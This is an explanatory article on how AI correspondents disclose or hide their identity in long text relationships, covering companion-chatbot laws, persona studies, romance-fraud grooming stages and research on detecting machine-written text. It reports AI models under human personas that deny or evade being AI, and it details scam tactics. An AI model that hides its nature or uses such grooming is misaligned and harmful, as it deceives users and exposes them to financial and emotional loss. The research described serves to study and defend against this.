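# Disclosure of AI identity in long-running text relationships

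## What does it mean for an AI to disclose itself in a text relationship?

Disclosure of AI identity is any act that tells a person they are corresponding with an artificial intelligence (AI) system. It matters because people now form friendships and romances by text with correspondents they never meet, some of which are AI systems. Some people knowingly install a companion chatbot, such as Replika, which is an AI product built to sustain a personal relationship with its user. Others answer a message from a stranger or match with someone on a dating app, and don't know that the person they get to know over the following weeks is a program. The company or person who runs the AI correspondent and writes its instructions is called the operator. Operators range from registered businesses to individual fraudsters.

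The European Union and several US states now require operators to give some form of notice. How much a notice helps depends on who reads it, what they already believed, and how far the relationship has developed.

### From a chat to a relationship

A long-running text relationship is a written exchange with the same correspondent over days, weeks or months, in which each side builds on what was said before. Most exchanges with AI systems are single chats instead. In *Why human-AI relationships need socioaffective alignment*, Kirk, Gabriel and colleagues (2025) take three marks of a relationship from social psychology: what each party does affects how things turn out for the other, neither party could be replaced without the relationship losing its character, and past exchanges shape later ones. With an AI, they argue, the user's perception of these things is mainly what matters, and whether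 the machine feels anything in return is largely irrelevant.

An AI's memory of past conversations seems to matter a great deal to how a relationship with it develops. In *Memory-Driven Self-Disclosure and Relational Turning Points*, Sumida, Saeki and colleagues (2026) had 24 students talk with a voice agent for about five minutes a day over ten sessions. The software stored a summary of each session and opened the next with a remark about something the student had mentioned before. Students enjoyed a session more when it felt natural and pleasant, but this effect did not carry over to the next one. When students rated the agent's memory higher than usual, however, they were more comfortable with personal topics in the following session. The study is small, used speech rather than text, and relied on the students' own ratings, so it is only a hint about the mechanism. Still, it fits older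 work. *Before Bringing It Up* (2026), on the use of memory in AI companions, cites a month-long study by Bickmore and Picard in which a computer agent's deliberate relationship-building behaviour affected users' liking, trust and willingness to continue.

Routine also matters, because a good-morning message that always comes becomes part of the recipient's morning. Mutual confidences matter too, although an AI correspondent invents its half. Requests come late in these relationships. In romance-baiting, a fraud in which weeks of friendly or romantic messages precede a push towards a fake investment, nobody mentions money at the start. One notice at the top of a single chat covers both the first impression and the request because they are minutes apart, but in a long relationship they may be two months apart, and the opening notice may not cover the request.

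New York's law on AI companions, in the text published by the New York State Senate, covers systems designed to simulate a "sustained human or human-like relationship". The law firm Alston & Bird summarises the test in three parts: the system retains information from earlier conversations, asks unprompted emotional questions, and keeps up a dialogue about matters personal to the user. California's definition is a little broader. It covers human-like systems that can meet social needs and keep a relationship going across several interactions, and, as the Future of Privacy Forum's *Understanding the New Wave of Chatbot Legislation* notes, it doesn't mention stored history or unprompted questions.

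### Believing, doubting, knowing

A person in a text relationship with an AI may be an unaware user, who believes the correspondent is human, or an aware user, who knows it is an AI. A person may also be unsure which it is.

Suppose a man has written to "Dana" every evening for five weeks, and one night the line "Dana is an AI" appears above the chat. If he thought Dana was a nurse in Leeds, he learns that he was wrong about her the whole time, and he has to reconsider everything he told her and everything he was about to do for her. If he had already begun to wonder, because her replies arrive within seconds at any hour, the line settles the question. If he picked Dana from a menu of characters in a companion app, he learns nothing new. The line may irritate him or briefly interrupt the story, or he may not read it.

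*RealityTest*, a 2026 study from the UK government's AI Security Institute, found that most of the UK adults it surveyed had at some time been unsure whether they were talking to an AI. The study sorts such situations by what the user knows and what the operator wants. In customer service, the user typically doesn't know they are talking to an AI, but user and operator want roughly the same thing. In scams and fake dating profiles, the user doesn't know and the operator profits from that. With companions and role-play, the user knows at first, but that awareness may fade as the weeks pass. This last observation is thinly supported, since only seven of the 356 coded reports concerned companions or AI therapy.

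In the 1960s, Joseph Weizenbaum created ELIZA, a program that imitated a psychotherapist by following a few fixed rules. He recalled that his secretary had watched him build it for months and surely knew what it was, yet after a few exchanges with it she asked him to leave the room. Kirk and colleagues retell the episode to show that people can respond socially to a machine without anyone deceiving them. "Aware" therefore describes the answer a person would give if asked what they were writing to, not how the conversation feels to them.

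### Where an AI's account of itself comes from

How an AI system describes itself depends on its training and on the text it is processing at the time, so it is misleading to think of it as revealing or hiding an inner record of being an AI. A language model, the kind of program behind modern chatbots, takes a stretch of text and produces a plausible continuation, piece by piece. It learns to do this from enormous quantities of writing, most of it by people. Developers then train it further on conversations until it dependably plays one side of an exchange.

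The user does not see all of that text. Before the first message, the operator supplies instructions, often called a system prompt, that stay in force throughout the conversation. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), the company's rulebook for model behavior, ranks OpenAI's own rules first, then the operator's instructions, then the user's. It also acknowledges that users may not know the operator's instructions exist.

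Those instructions can include a persona, a character with a name and life story that the operator wants the AI to play. One sentence is enough, such as "You are Dana, 34, a nurse in Leeds, recently divorced." The model then continues the text as Dana would, and if the user asks about her childhood, it will make one up. If the user asks whether she is human, the model's training towards honest answers conflicts with the persona's claim to a human life. The operator's wording can determine which prevails.

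Diep (2025), in *AI Identity Disclosure Under Professional Personas*, found that adding one sentence to a model's instructions can greatly increase how often it discloses that it is an AI. He told sixteen freely downloadable models that they were a renowned neurosurgeon with 25 years of experience, then asked about their expertise, starting with how they had acquired their knowledge. Some models described medical school and surgical training, and only 22.7% of all replies acknowledged being an AI. Adding an instruction to always prioritise honesty raised this to just 26.2%, while adding "If asked about your true nature, answer honestly" raised it to 66.6%. The models were evidently able to disclose this without the added instruction. Diep never asked outright whether the speaker was an AI, so the figures measure only what models volunteer.

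In the October 2025 version of OpenAI's rulebook, which the company has since revised, the rule against lying is a default that an operator may override with an explicit instruction. The rulebook gives the example of a bot named Fred, whose operator wants to hide that it runs on GPT-4, an OpenAI model. In the approved reply, Fred evades the question by saying that he isn't sure and is just a bot named Fred. He conceals which company's model he runs on but still admits to being a bot, and disclosure of AI identity concerns only whether he is a bot. Anthropic's *Usage Policy*, which binds operators who build on that company's models, makes the same distinction. Anyone running a consumer chatbot must tell users that they are dealing with an AI, but need not name the model. The policy also forbids using the models to convince people that they are talking with a human.

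### Four ways of making identity known

The most familiar form of disclosure is a notice shown by the app or service, such as a label beside the correspondent's name or an opening message. The operator or the platform has to add it, and Anthropic requires one at the start of each chat session or in the product's interface. In *Disclosure by Design*, Gausen, Wallbridge and colleagues (2026) looked at the labels on Claude, Anthropic's chatbot, and on Character.AI, a platform for AI characters, and found both in small type. They suspect that the small type may be deliberate, a way to satisfy the rule without disturbing users who want immersion. A small label fails when people stop noticing it, and labelling fails completely when the operator means to deceive. A fraudster who runs a model behind an ordinary messaging account has no reason to add a label, and the messaging platform may not know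 that a machine is typing. If honest operators all use labels, people may also start to read a missing label as a sign that the correspondent is human.

A reminder is a notice repeated during or between conversations with someone who has already been told. The difficulty for the operator is timing. New York requires a notification at the beginning of an interaction, though not more than once a day, and then at least every three hours while the interaction continues, according to Public.Law's *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1702* (2025). That schedule suits a long evening in an app but not texting, where it is unclear what counts as one interaction. Someone who sends one message at breakfast, another at lunch and three before bed could have had one interaction, three or five. Mondaq's *California and New York Launch AI Companion Safety Laws* notes that the law does not specify how to tell.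 Reminders can also lose their effect through repetition, and they break a fiction that some users have knowingly chosen.

An AI can also disclose on request, by saying that it is an AI when the user asks. The model developer has to train this behaviour in, the operator has to leave it in place, and the user has to ask. Gausen and colleagues favour this approach because it can work in any app that uses the model and lets role-play continue until the user wants to stop. In their view, the AI should answer questions about its identity, such as "Are you a human?", truthfully in every setting, but a companion may answer questions about its role in character, for example by saying yes to "Are you my girlfriend?"

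Its weakness is that it depends on all three parties doing their part. An unaware user has no reason to ask. A doubtful one may hold back, and *RealityTest* found that direct questions were rarer in dating scenarios, probably because the question would insult a real match. Asking is presumably harder still after two months of sharing confidences. If the person does ask, the answer may be a joke or a change of subject, and in tests by Gausen and colleagues, an instruction never to admit to being an AI suppressed the true answer almost entirely. They considered a fixed code phrase that would always force an honest reply, but decided against it because people would have to know the phrase and an attacker would know exactly which response to train away.

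The last route is a technical mark of origin. A model developer can bias a model's word choices so that a detector can later find a statistical pattern in them (a watermark), or attach a signed record of where a file came from. The developer has to add the mark, and the platform has to look for it and display the result. If the platform does not, the user must find a checking tool and know how to read it. Both methods work poorly for chat messages, because short messages give a detector little text to analyze and an attached record is lost when someone copies the words into another app. An operator who runs a downloadable model can also leave the mark out. Even a working mark shows only that a machine composed the words, which would also be true if a human correspondent had a chatbot polish his messages.

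If a fraudster runs Dana, the man who believes she is a nurse will get no notice or reminder that she is an AI. He has to rely on a question he does not think to ask or a mark that nobody checks. The man who picked Dana from a menu can have all four forms of disclosure and learn nothing, because he already knows she is an AI.

### Two aims

Lawmakers want disclosure to prevent deception, so that nobody gives trust, secrets or money to a machine in the belief that it is a person. They also want it to prevent unhealthy attachment, a bond that leaves the user worse off, for instance by crowding out other people. California's law on companion chatbots addresses both aims in one notification. *CA SB243*, as published on LegiScan, requires operators to remind users they know to be minors, at least every three hours, to take a break and to tell them again that the chatbot is not human.

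Frei and Sparzynski (2025), in *Why Simple Bot Transparency Won't Protect Users From AI Companions*, argue that most disclosure laws target deception and leave the emotional risks largely unaddressed. The EU's AI Act, for example, drops the duty to inform where it is obvious to a reasonable person that the system is an AI. That exemption makes sense for preventing deception, but it can remove the duty in the case that raises concerns about attachment, where the user of a companion app knows it is an AI.

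Evidence that disclosure prevents deception does not show that it limits attachment, and evidence that it fails to limit attachment does not show that it fails to prevent deception. Suppose an experiment showed that a label raised the share of people who correctly identified a machine from half to nearly all. The label would have reduced deception, but the experiment would not show how many hours those people went on to spend with the machine or how they would feel if it disappeared. Similarly, if aware users stayed just as attached after a hundred reminders, that would not show whether a single notice could have stopped a man who believed Dana the nurse was real from sending her money. The two aims can also conflict. Frei and Sparzynski report that knowing a system is artificial can increase trust and openness, particularly among socially anxious users, so a notice that corrects a false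 belief might also deepen the bond.

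## How do people come to trust someone they know only through messages?

The man who believes that Dana is a nurse in Leeds came to trust her gradually. Long before a program could take part, psychologists and communication researchers studied how trust grows between people who only write to each other, and their theories still explain much of it. Almost all of that work concerns people who assume a human is writing, so it describes the unaware user. Many of the best-documented cases are frauds, because fraudsters build such relationships deliberately and their victims can describe afterwards what happened.

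### Getting close without meeting

In the 1980s many researchers expected written exchanges to stay impersonal and businesslike because they lack voice, face and posture. Experiments then showed that groups working together online got to know each other more slowly than groups in one room, but could become closer over a longer period. In *Computer-Mediated Communication*, Walther (1996) called exchanges that become more intimate than a face-to-face relationship "hyperpersonal" and explained them by four factors that work together.

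A writer chooses what to show. Dana can mention the patient whose hand she held and leave out her temper, which would be hard to hide over a weekend together. The reader has little to go on and fills the gaps generously, so a woman who is kind about her patients and likes the same band seems kind and likeable in general. Text also gives both of them time to draft, delete and rewrite, and they can give the words the attention that posture and surroundings would take up face to face. Finally, each responds to the other's flattering picture. If the reader treats Dana as wise, she writes more thoughtfully, which confirms his opinion of her. AURA Lab's *Hyperpersonal Model*, a university summary of the theory, describes this last part as a loop of behavioral confirmation.

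He has therefore imagined much of the Dana he trusts. Normally he would find out how much when they met. Whitty (2013) points out in *The Scammers Persuasive Techniques Model* that most people who use dating sites try to meet within weeks to find out whether the profile matches the person. A relationship that stays in text postpones that check. The model explains how people can come to idealise someone but not how often they do, and plenty of people write to a colleague every day without idealising anybody.

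Social penetration theory, which the psychologists Irwin Altman and Dalmas Taylor set out in 1973, explains closeness by what people tell each other. Over time they cover more topics and go deeper into each, because one confidence invites another. If Dana writes to a friend that her divorce left her ashamed, he will probably reply with something equally personal. That gives her the means to hurt him, and when she doesn't, he takes it as a reason to trust her and tell her more. In an ordinary friendship he is right to, because she has taken the same risk. If she invented the divorce, the exchange looks the same to him, but only he has risked anything.

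According to Timothy Levine's truth-default theory, people presume that others are honest, usually without considering the alternative, until something triggers suspicion. The triggers include an obvious motive to lie, a shifty manner, a story that contradicts itself or known facts, and a warning from a third party. A correspondent who asks for nothing, tells a consistent story and can't be seen or heard sets off none of these triggers. In an early experiment by Steven McCornack and Levine, even people whom the researchers had made highly suspicious leaned towards believing what they were told.

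Levine considers the presumption of honesty adaptive because most communication is honest most of the time. A simple calculation supports this view. In *Who can spot an online romance scam?*, 261 people in the UK read a definition of the romance scam and then judged ten fake and ten genuine dating profiles. On average they got 13.5 of the 20 right, compared with the 10 expected from guessing, and they did about equally well on the fake and genuine profiles. Suppose that one in a hundred profiles on a dating site is fake. A dater with that level of skill who judged a hundred profiles would reject about 32 honest people and have about a two-in-three chance of catching the fraudster. A dater who believed everyone would make only one mistake. Believing people is therefore not foolish as a general policy, although that one mistake could be ruinous.

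### From the profile to the tenth payment

Whitty interviewed 20 people aged 38 to 71, most of them women, who had believed in an online romance that turned out to be a fraud. Sixteen had lost money, between £300 and £240,000, and the relationships had lasted from a couple of months to three years. The stage model she drew from these interviews, most of which took three to five hours, became the dominant framework in the field, as Lazarus, Whittaker and colleagues found in their review, *What do we know about online romance fraud studies?*

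The model starts before the first message, with a person who hopes to find an ideal partner. The fraudster then supplies a profile to match, with a stolen, attractive photograph. Fake men tended to be professionals, businessmen or soldiers, often widowed with a child. Fake women tended to be poor students or to have low-paid jobs such as nursing, a pattern Dana would fit. Some profiles contained very little, and victims inferred more than was written. This is idealisation in Walther's sense, and a thin profile presumably leaves more room for it than a full one.

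Soon the fraudster declares his love and suggests moving from the dating site to email or a messaging app. In *Love as Bait*, a review of 50 studies of how these frauds work, Schokkenbroek and Snaphaan (2025) note that the move isolates the target and takes the conversation away from the site's monitoring and reporting tools. The move also removes a third party who might have warned the target, and according to truth-default theory, such a warning triggers suspicion.

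In the next stage, grooming, the fraudster builds trust before making any serious request. The fraudster claims to live or work abroad, which explains why the couple cannot meet and allows the idealisation to go uncorrected. Whitty's interviewees received poetic emails and chatted by instant message every morning and evening. One of them, Judy, chatted for about two hours a night and said that "you live for that email to come through in the morning". The interviewees continually reread the messages, which they could not have done with a spoken conversation. They also revealed things they had never told anyone, including former partners.

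In return, the victims received invented confidences, such as stories of a successful career or past suffering. *Tainted Love* (2023), a review of 44 studies of romance fraud, calls this "pseudo-self-disclosure". The review also describes a Malaysian analysis of 60 scam chats, which began with polite accounts of the writer's personality and work, moved on to religion and attraction, and ended in gratitude and requests for money. The chats are better evidence of this sequence than interviews, which rely on memory. They show the gradual deepening that social penetration theory describes, except that the fraudster's disclosures were made up. The victims' confidences were true and useful to the fraudsters. Fiona, another of Whitty's interviewees, told her correspondent that she dreamed of living in France and, when he asked, how much money she had.

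One man's experience suggests that this stage matters more than knowing about scams. He broke off with one correspondent after two weeks, when a supposed business trip to Nigeria led to a request for money. At the same time, he was writing to another fraudster, who claimed to be in Romania. This one waited more than a year before asking for anything, and the man thought the relationship was genuine.

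Towards the end of the grooming, the fraudster often tests the victim by asking for a gift or a small sum. Whitty attributes the test's effect to the foot-in-the-door technique, in which people who have agreed to a small request tend to agree to a larger one later because they want to act consistently. The test also helps the fraudster because he loses little if the victim refuses, and he learns that he needs to go back to grooming. Some fraudsters instead ask for too much first. One victim was asked to send £2,000 for an airfare, could not afford it, and sent half.

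The main request usually comes as a crisis, such as a car accident, a wound or a parcel stuck at customs, that leaves no time to check. By then the request may fit a story the victim already knows. *Tainted Love* summarises one researcher's finding that fraudsters mention their finances in passing early on and return to the subject later, so that the eventual problem sounds familiar. A coherent story gives the victim no reason to abandon the truth default. Fiona's correspondent asked for nothing during a month of grooming, then wrote "Pleeeeease Help", and she sent more than £90,000 over a weekend.

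Whitty's interviewees were often careful. They asked for evidence and received boarding passes, official-looking letters and news from the country where the correspondent was supposed to be. One woman wondered why an American general would fly from Iraq to Amsterdam with a Nigerian airline, and thought of Nigerian email scams. When she raised this, the fraudster added a Nigerian ambassador to the story. Whitty therefore rejects the idea that victims simply respond to emotion and overlook the details. She prefers the theory of cognitive dissonance, in which people who notice a conflict between two beliefs feel discomfort and may reduce it by explaining one away. The odd choice of airline conflicted with what the woman had come to believe about the general through a long, affectionate correspondence.

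After the first payment come more crises or a steady run of small requests. The lovers are always about to be united: the victim buys the ticket, and then there is an accident on the way to the airport. Whitty compares this to a slot machine that stops one symbol short of a win. Victims also want to rescue what they have already invested, although what most of them hoped to rescue was the relationship and not the money. Most had heard from a friend or relative that they were being deceived, and had dismissed it. (What people do when they finally learn the truth bears on late disclosure, a later subject.)

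The stages of the fraud do not always follow a fixed order. When victims resist, fraudsters go back to grooming, or fall silent until the victim becomes anxious. According to *Tainted Love*, a Dutch researcher who interviewed nine victims came to see grooming as continuing throughout the fraud. Schokkenbroek and Snaphaan also include loops in their nine-part description. They compared ten earlier models and found that none drew directly on offenders' accounts. Whitty spoke only to people who had believed the fraudster for a while, so her model describes how the fraud proceeds when it works and cannot show how many people stop replying at each point.

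It also describes mainly one kind of fraud, in which the victim pays to help a loved one. *A scoping review of online romance scams* (2026), which covers 62 studies, separates advance-fee scams from investment scams. Romance-baiting is an investment scam, and Asyalı et al. (2026), in *Fake it till you make it*, argue that it also exploits the victim's wish for personal growth. Both kinds of scam begin with a similar long, friendly period, but sending money to an investment can feel prudent, so a person who would never pay a stranger's hospital bill may still be vulnerable.

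### Lonely, naive or neither

Popular accounts of romance fraud tend to attribute it to the victim's character. Buchanan and Whitty (2013), in *The online dating romance scam*, tested this on two groups. The first was 853 members of a large dating company's UK sites. Of these, 137 said a scammer had fooled them at some time, and about 20 of the 137 had lost money. The second was 397 users of a support site for victims, most of whom had been deceived. The researchers expected victims to be lonelier, more extraverted, more agreeable, less neurotic, keener on new and intense sensations, and more romantic in their beliefs.

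In both groups, only the romantic beliefs made a difference. The main one was idealisation, which the questionnaire measured with three statements, such as that the relationship with one's "true love" will be nearly perfect. In the support-site group, the odds of having been fooled were 1.25 times as high for each extra point on this scale. The paper converts this to an effect size of d = 0.12, where d is the gap between two groups in standard deviations, and concludes that the effect is too small to be of much practical use.

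That conversion probably understates the effect, because it covers a difference of only one point. On a scale with a standard deviation of roughly four, the people who had been fooled scored on average about two points higher than the others in the dating-site group and about three points higher in the support-site group, or about half and three quarters of a standard deviation. Still, no dating company could use these scores to pick out future victims. In a random pair of one fooled and one unfooled dater from the dating-site group, the fooled one would be the more idealistic only about 63 times in 100.

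It is unclear whether loneliness makes people more vulnerable to romance fraud. In the support-site group, people who had lost money scored about four points higher on a 20-question loneliness scale than those who had been fooled but lost nothing. Loneliness was no longer a predictor once the analysis accounted for romantic beliefs and the other traits. The fraud itself could also have caused the higher scores, since these people had lost what they took for a partner. The dating-site study compared victims with other online daters, so it could have missed an effect if loneliness exposes people to fraud by leading them to join dating sites. *Scammed by Love* (Cole, 2024) found that the amount lost was significantly correlated with age (r = 0.58) but not with loneliness or trust, though with 31 victims it could easily have missed a modest effect.

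The evidence on naivety is mixed. Whitty (2016), in *Do You Love Me?*, compared 200 victims of romance scams with 10,723 members of a UK survey panel who had never fallen for any mass-marketing fraud. The victims were better educated, contrary to her prediction, and 63% of them were between 35 and 54. They scored higher on sensation seeking, "urgency" (a tendency to act rashly under strong emotion) and a measure of addictive disposition, and lower on kindness. Victims also appear to have been more trusting of other people, which is the best evidence in these studies that victims are naive. But the paper is inconsistent on this point, because the abstract describes victims as more "trustworthy", a separate trait for which the results show no significant effect. All the variables together, including age, sex and education, gave a fit of 0.35 on a measure that runs from 0 to 1 (Nagelkerke's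 R²), so they distinguish victims from non-victims to some extent, but this figure does not show how much any single trait contributes.

These findings conflict in places. Sensation seeking mattered in the panel study but not among the daters, perhaps because sensation seekers are more likely to use dating sites. Victims in the panel study were more impulsive, yet in *Who can spot an online romance scam?* impulsive participants were better at telling fake profiles from genuine ones, again contrary to the prediction. Judging a stranger's profile for a survey may be a different task from resisting an urgent plea after four months of letters. If so, skill at spotting fakes on day one does little to predict what happens later. Romantic beliefs are the only trait linked to both victimization and poorer judgment of the profiles.

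All of these studies depend on people who say they were victims, which distorts the results. Someone who still trusts the fraudster will answer "no" and be counted in the comparison group. Buchanan and Whitty let respondents say that others called it a scam but they disagreed, and only six people across both groups who had used dating sites chose that answer. Shame keeps other victims from answering at all, while a support site attracts the most distressed. More than 250,000 people were invited to take the dating-site survey, and fewer than one in 200 completed it. Researchers also measured personality after the fraud. Whitty suspects that this explains the odd result on kindness, because fraudsters isolate victims from their friends, and someone with few friends has few chances to cheer them up. Non-victims also include people whom no fraudster ever approached. Nearly all the data on victims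 come from rich countries, and Malaysia was the only exception that Lazarus and colleagues found.

There is little evidence that loneliness explains who gives in once a fraudster has made contact. There is slightly more evidence for naivety if it means being trusting, and very little if it means being uneducated or careless. A tendency to idealise partners does seem to raise the risk, but many victims don't have it, and many people who do are never defrauded. About one in six of the dating-site respondents had been fooled at some time, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that only an unusual type of person falls for these frauds.

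The correspondence itself probably explains more. The correspondents described in the interviews wrote at the same hours every day and showed interest in small things, such as one woman's childhood nightmares and what she liked to drink. They answered confidences with their own, gave a reason for not meeting, and stayed on good terms for months without asking for much. Their messages also remained on the screen to be reread. Most people would take this as evidence of a decent person, and usually they would be right. But no one in these studies varied one feature while keeping the others fixed, so how much each contributes is a matter of judgment, and victims may overrate what they remember best.

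### What the other side has to supply

Most of these mechanisms take place in the reader's mind. They require certain messages, but they work whether or not a person sent those messages and meant them.

| Mechanism | What has to come from the correspondent | Does it need a human? |
|---|---|---|
| Selective self-presentation | An attractive and consistent life story | No |
| Idealisation | Very little, since the reader fills the gaps | No |
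| Editing time | Well-worded messages | No |
| Feedback | Replies that fit and reward the reader's picture | No for the effect on the reader; yes if two people are to change each other |
| Reciprocal self-disclosure | Confidences of similar weight | No for the feeling of closeness; yes for a shared risk |
| Truth default | Nothing that triggers suspicion | No |
| Routine | Messages at regular times | No |
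| Small requests before large ones | Patience and a plausible reason | No |
| Checking by meeting | A person who turns up | Yes |

Fraud gangs used ready-made messages before they had chatbots. Schokkenbroek and Snaphaan quote a playbook that lists greetings with the instruction to pick one, and some groups train recruits in what to say next. A worker who copies these lines contributes labour, and perhaps some skill in choosing among them, but no feelings that the victim could be responding to. Scam workers now use language models for part of this labour, and a seven-day texting experiment has tested whether a model can do it alone.

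Three entries in the table do depend, at least in part, on the correspondent being human. The first is meeting, which is why fraudsters work so hard on excuses for not doing it. The second is feedback, because two people can change each other only if there is a person on each side. The third is shared risk. A friend who confides something painful and true gives the recipient a reason to trust her that an invented confidence does not, although the recipient cannot tell the two apart by reading them.

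## Can people tell from the messages that the other side is a machine?

A man who believes that Dana is a nurse will discover otherwise from her messages only if something in them seems wrong to him and he draws the right conclusion. People are bad at detecting deception even when the deceiver is human. *Accuracy of Deception Judgments* (Bond and DePaulo, 2006) pooled 206 documents in which 24,483 people tried to tell lies from truths without training or special aids. They were right 54% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. They recognised 61% of the truths but only 47% of the lies, because they tended to believe what they heard, as truth-default theory predicts.

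Hartwig and Bond (2011), in *Why do lie-catchers fail?*, considered two explanations. People may rely on the wrong cues (they strongly associate lying with seeming incompetent, for example), or lies may leave few cues to find. The shortage of cues is clearly part of the answer. When researchers pooled the evidence on 158 possible signs of lying, most had no connection with it and the rest had only a weak one. A vague answer, for instance, is weak evidence of lying if many honest people are vague too.

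Written lies leave some traces. In *What Lies Beneath*, Toma and Hancock compared the real height, weight and age of 78 online daters with their profiles and used software to analyse their self-descriptions. Daters with less accurate profiles wrote "I" less often, used more negations (such as "not boring" instead of "exciting") and wrote less. Human readers missed these traces, and *Lovelorn liars leave linguistic leads* (Barncard, 2012), a university account of the work, calls most people "terrible" at identifying a liar. Toma and Hancock attribute the traces to liars' emotions and their efforts to manage impressions. A language model playing Dana has no real weight to be embarrassed about, so there is little reason to expect the same traces in its messages.

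### Clues that readers miss

Recent studies mostly find that people cannot recognise machine-written text. Ramos (2026), in *Is it Cake or is it AI?*, reviewed 30 studies from 2025 and 2026 on telling AI-generated text, images and voices from human ones. Of the 24 accuracy figures for text, only two were clearly above 50%. This count slightly understates how well people did, because Ramos based the margins of error on the number of judges, regardless of how many texts each one read. As a result, two admissions raters who recognised AI-written personal statements 97% and 99% of the time are not counted as clearly above 50%. Most of the other figures for text are close to 50%. In *Can Humans Tell?* (2026), 1,054 people could not tell human-written news from AI-written news, even when the model was small enough to run on a good home computer.

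In *Socially fluent AI decouples conversational signals from source identity in online interaction*, Yan, Jin and colleagues (2026) came closer to the situation of an unaware user. They had 786 people work by text chat in groups of three, without telling them that some teammates were AI agents. Afterwards, the participants labelled 31.7% of the AI teammates and 27.6% of the human ones as AI, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

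The messages contained plenty of clues to which participant was an AI. In groups of two humans and one AI, a statistical model picked out the AI 95% of the time, compared with a third of the time for guessing. The AIs used fewer function words (small grammatical words such as "the" and "of"), a more varied vocabulary and a more positive tone. In their explanations, the human participants mentioned fast replies and scripted-sounding lines, which were poor guides to who was an AI. They also tended to take a conversational style as a sign of a human, although the AIs' style was more conversational. Detecting an AI is therefore hard for a different reason than detecting lies, which leave few clues. However, people don't count function words while chatting, and the statistical model had learned from labelled chats with the same AI agents, an advantage that no one on a dating app has.

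*Human heuristics for AI-generated language are flawed* (Jakesch, Hancock and Naaman, 2023) had already identified some of the mistaken rules of thumb. In six experiments, about 4,600 people judged whether a human or an AI had written self-descriptions of the kind found on dating, professional and home-rental sites, and they were right 50–52% of the time. They took first-person pronouns and mentions of family as signs of a human author, although both were just as common in the AI-written texts, as one would expect from models that learn from human writing. The researchers then used people's rules of thumb to produce AI texts that readers judged human more often than real human ones. Dana sounds more human if she writes "I still ring my mum every Sunday", and an operator can easily add such a line.

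Practice may help people recognise some kinds of AI-written text. *Is This Book AI-Generated?* (2026) cites research in which training raised accuracy only to about 55%. However, it also cites a study in which people who use language models daily for writing recognised AI-written non-fiction with high accuracy. That skill may not carry over to chat, since Yan and colleagues found no reliable link between AI literacy and detection.

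### When people know a machine is there

The participants in these experiments were asked who wrote the text, which most people never ask in ordinary life. Jiaqi Zhu and a colleague at the University of Michigan showed more than 1,300 US adults AI-written personal messages, such as an emailed apology. According to PsyPost's *People remain blissfully ignorant of AI use in everyday messages*, those who were told nothing about the author showed no suspicion that AI had written the messages.

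A Turing test removes this obstacle, because the judge knows that a machine is present and tries to identify it. In *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test* (Jones and Bergen, 2026), 284 undergraduates and online workers took turns as the judge and as the human being judged. The judge chatted on a split screen with a person and a machine for up to five minutes, then chose which was human. A typical conversation had eight messages. Some of the language models received background information and an instruction to convince the judge that they were human. Others were also given the persona of a young, introverted person who knows internet culture and uses slang. In a second experiment, 205 people chatted for a full 15 minutes, and GPT-5 replaced GPT-4.5, which OpenAI had withdrawn. The table gives the share of rounds in which the judge picked the machine as the human.

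| Machine | 5-minute chats | 15-minute chats |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 with persona | 73% | – |
| GPT-5 with persona | – | 59% |
| LLaMa-3.1-405B with persona | 56% | 56% |
| LLaMa-3.1-405B without persona | 38% | – |
| GPT-4.5 without persona | 36% | – |
| ELIZA (1960s program) | 23% | 17% |
| GPT-4o without persona | 21% | – |

Judges who could not tell the difference would mistake the machine for the human half the time. They made that mistake much less often with ELIZA, so they were not guessing throughout. But when GPT-4.5 was given a persona, they chose it over a real person nearly three times in four. Jones and Bergen explain that judges compare each conversation partner with their own idea of how humans and machines write, and a machine can fit their idea of a human better than a particular person does. Some judges chose ELIZA because they thought an AI would not be so rude. How much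 judges knew about language models, or how often they used chatbots, had no consistent effect on their accuracy.

The persona made more difference than anything else in these results, and it may explain why people in other experiments have been better at detecting AIs. In one study reviewed by Ramos, 21 women chatted with a partner who might be an AI. Those who knew this beforehand were right 85% of the time, compared with 52% for those who did not. In *Book your room in the Turing Hotel!* (2026), people looking for AIs in group chats were 64% to 74% accurate, depending on the model. In *Message Humanness as a Predictor of AI's Perception as Human*, only 34% of 92 people took a health chatbot for a human after chatting for an average of 13 minutes, but there was no human comparison group, so it is hard to know how many would have called any partner artificial. A warning probably helps when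 little has been done to make the AI seem human. An operator can remove much of that benefit by giving a good model a well-chosen persona, and fraudsters have a strong motive to do this.

Software is better than people at telling the human from the machine. In *Inverse Turing Bench*, Hager, Rathi and colleagues (2026) gave automated judges pairs of transcripts from the five-minute experiment. GPTZero, a commercial detector that looks for statistical patterns in text, identified the human in 89% of pairs and was about as accurate whether or not the machine had a persona. When the machine had a persona, the accuracy of the language model Claude Opus 4.6 fell from 96% to 59%, and that of the original human judges fell from 69% to 40%. A suspicious dater could paste a chat into a detector like GPTZero. However, these transcripts come from older models and from judges who were often trying to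 expose the machine, so ordinary flirtation may contain fewer clues for the software.

### An expert's four months with "Ivana"

Robert Epstein corresponded for nearly four months with a program he took for a Russian woman, "Ivana", whom he had met through an online dating service. He described the experience in *From Russia, with Love*, published in Scientific American in 2007. Epstein was unusually well qualified to spot a chatbot. In the early 1990s he had directed the Loebner Prize competition, in which judges try to tell people from programs, and he was editing a book on the subject when the article appeared.

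He had clues early on. Ivana never phoned and was vague about meeting. She wrote repeatedly about her mother and friends but never about films, music or politics, and she ignored his mention of Vladimir Putin's latest crackdown. After two months he was concerned but, by his own account, not exactly suspicious. Each oddity had an innocent explanation. She lived in Russia, which made meeting difficult, and her poor English could account for the narrow range of topics and the missed remarks. He also admits he wanted to believe that a beautiful young woman cared about him.

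In January, Ivana mentioned a walk in a park, and he looked up the weather in her city. It had been 12°F (−11°C) and snowing heavily. He asked her about it and got no answer. After that he read her emails closely and saw that they barely responded to his. Finally he sent her a line of random keystrokes, signed with love, and received another long letter about her mother.

Ivana had been ignoring Epstein's remarks for some time, but he started to treat that as evidence only when he had another explanation in mind. The keystrokes convinced him because a woman reading his email would have been puzzled by them. But they showed only that nobody was reading, which would also be true if a fraudster were sending the same prepared letters to many men.

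A current language model would probably reply to nonsense with a joke about a cat on the keyboard, and it would also have responded to the remark about Putin. Ivana's failure to respond gave the bot away, but that is now one of the easiest faults for an operator to avoid. Typing nonsense may still help. Jones and Bergen found that judges who typed strange things were right more often than those who made small talk, though they may have been better judges to begin with. The missing phone calls and the implausible walk are more lasting clues, but a human fraudster would leave them too.

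### How often a suspicion is right

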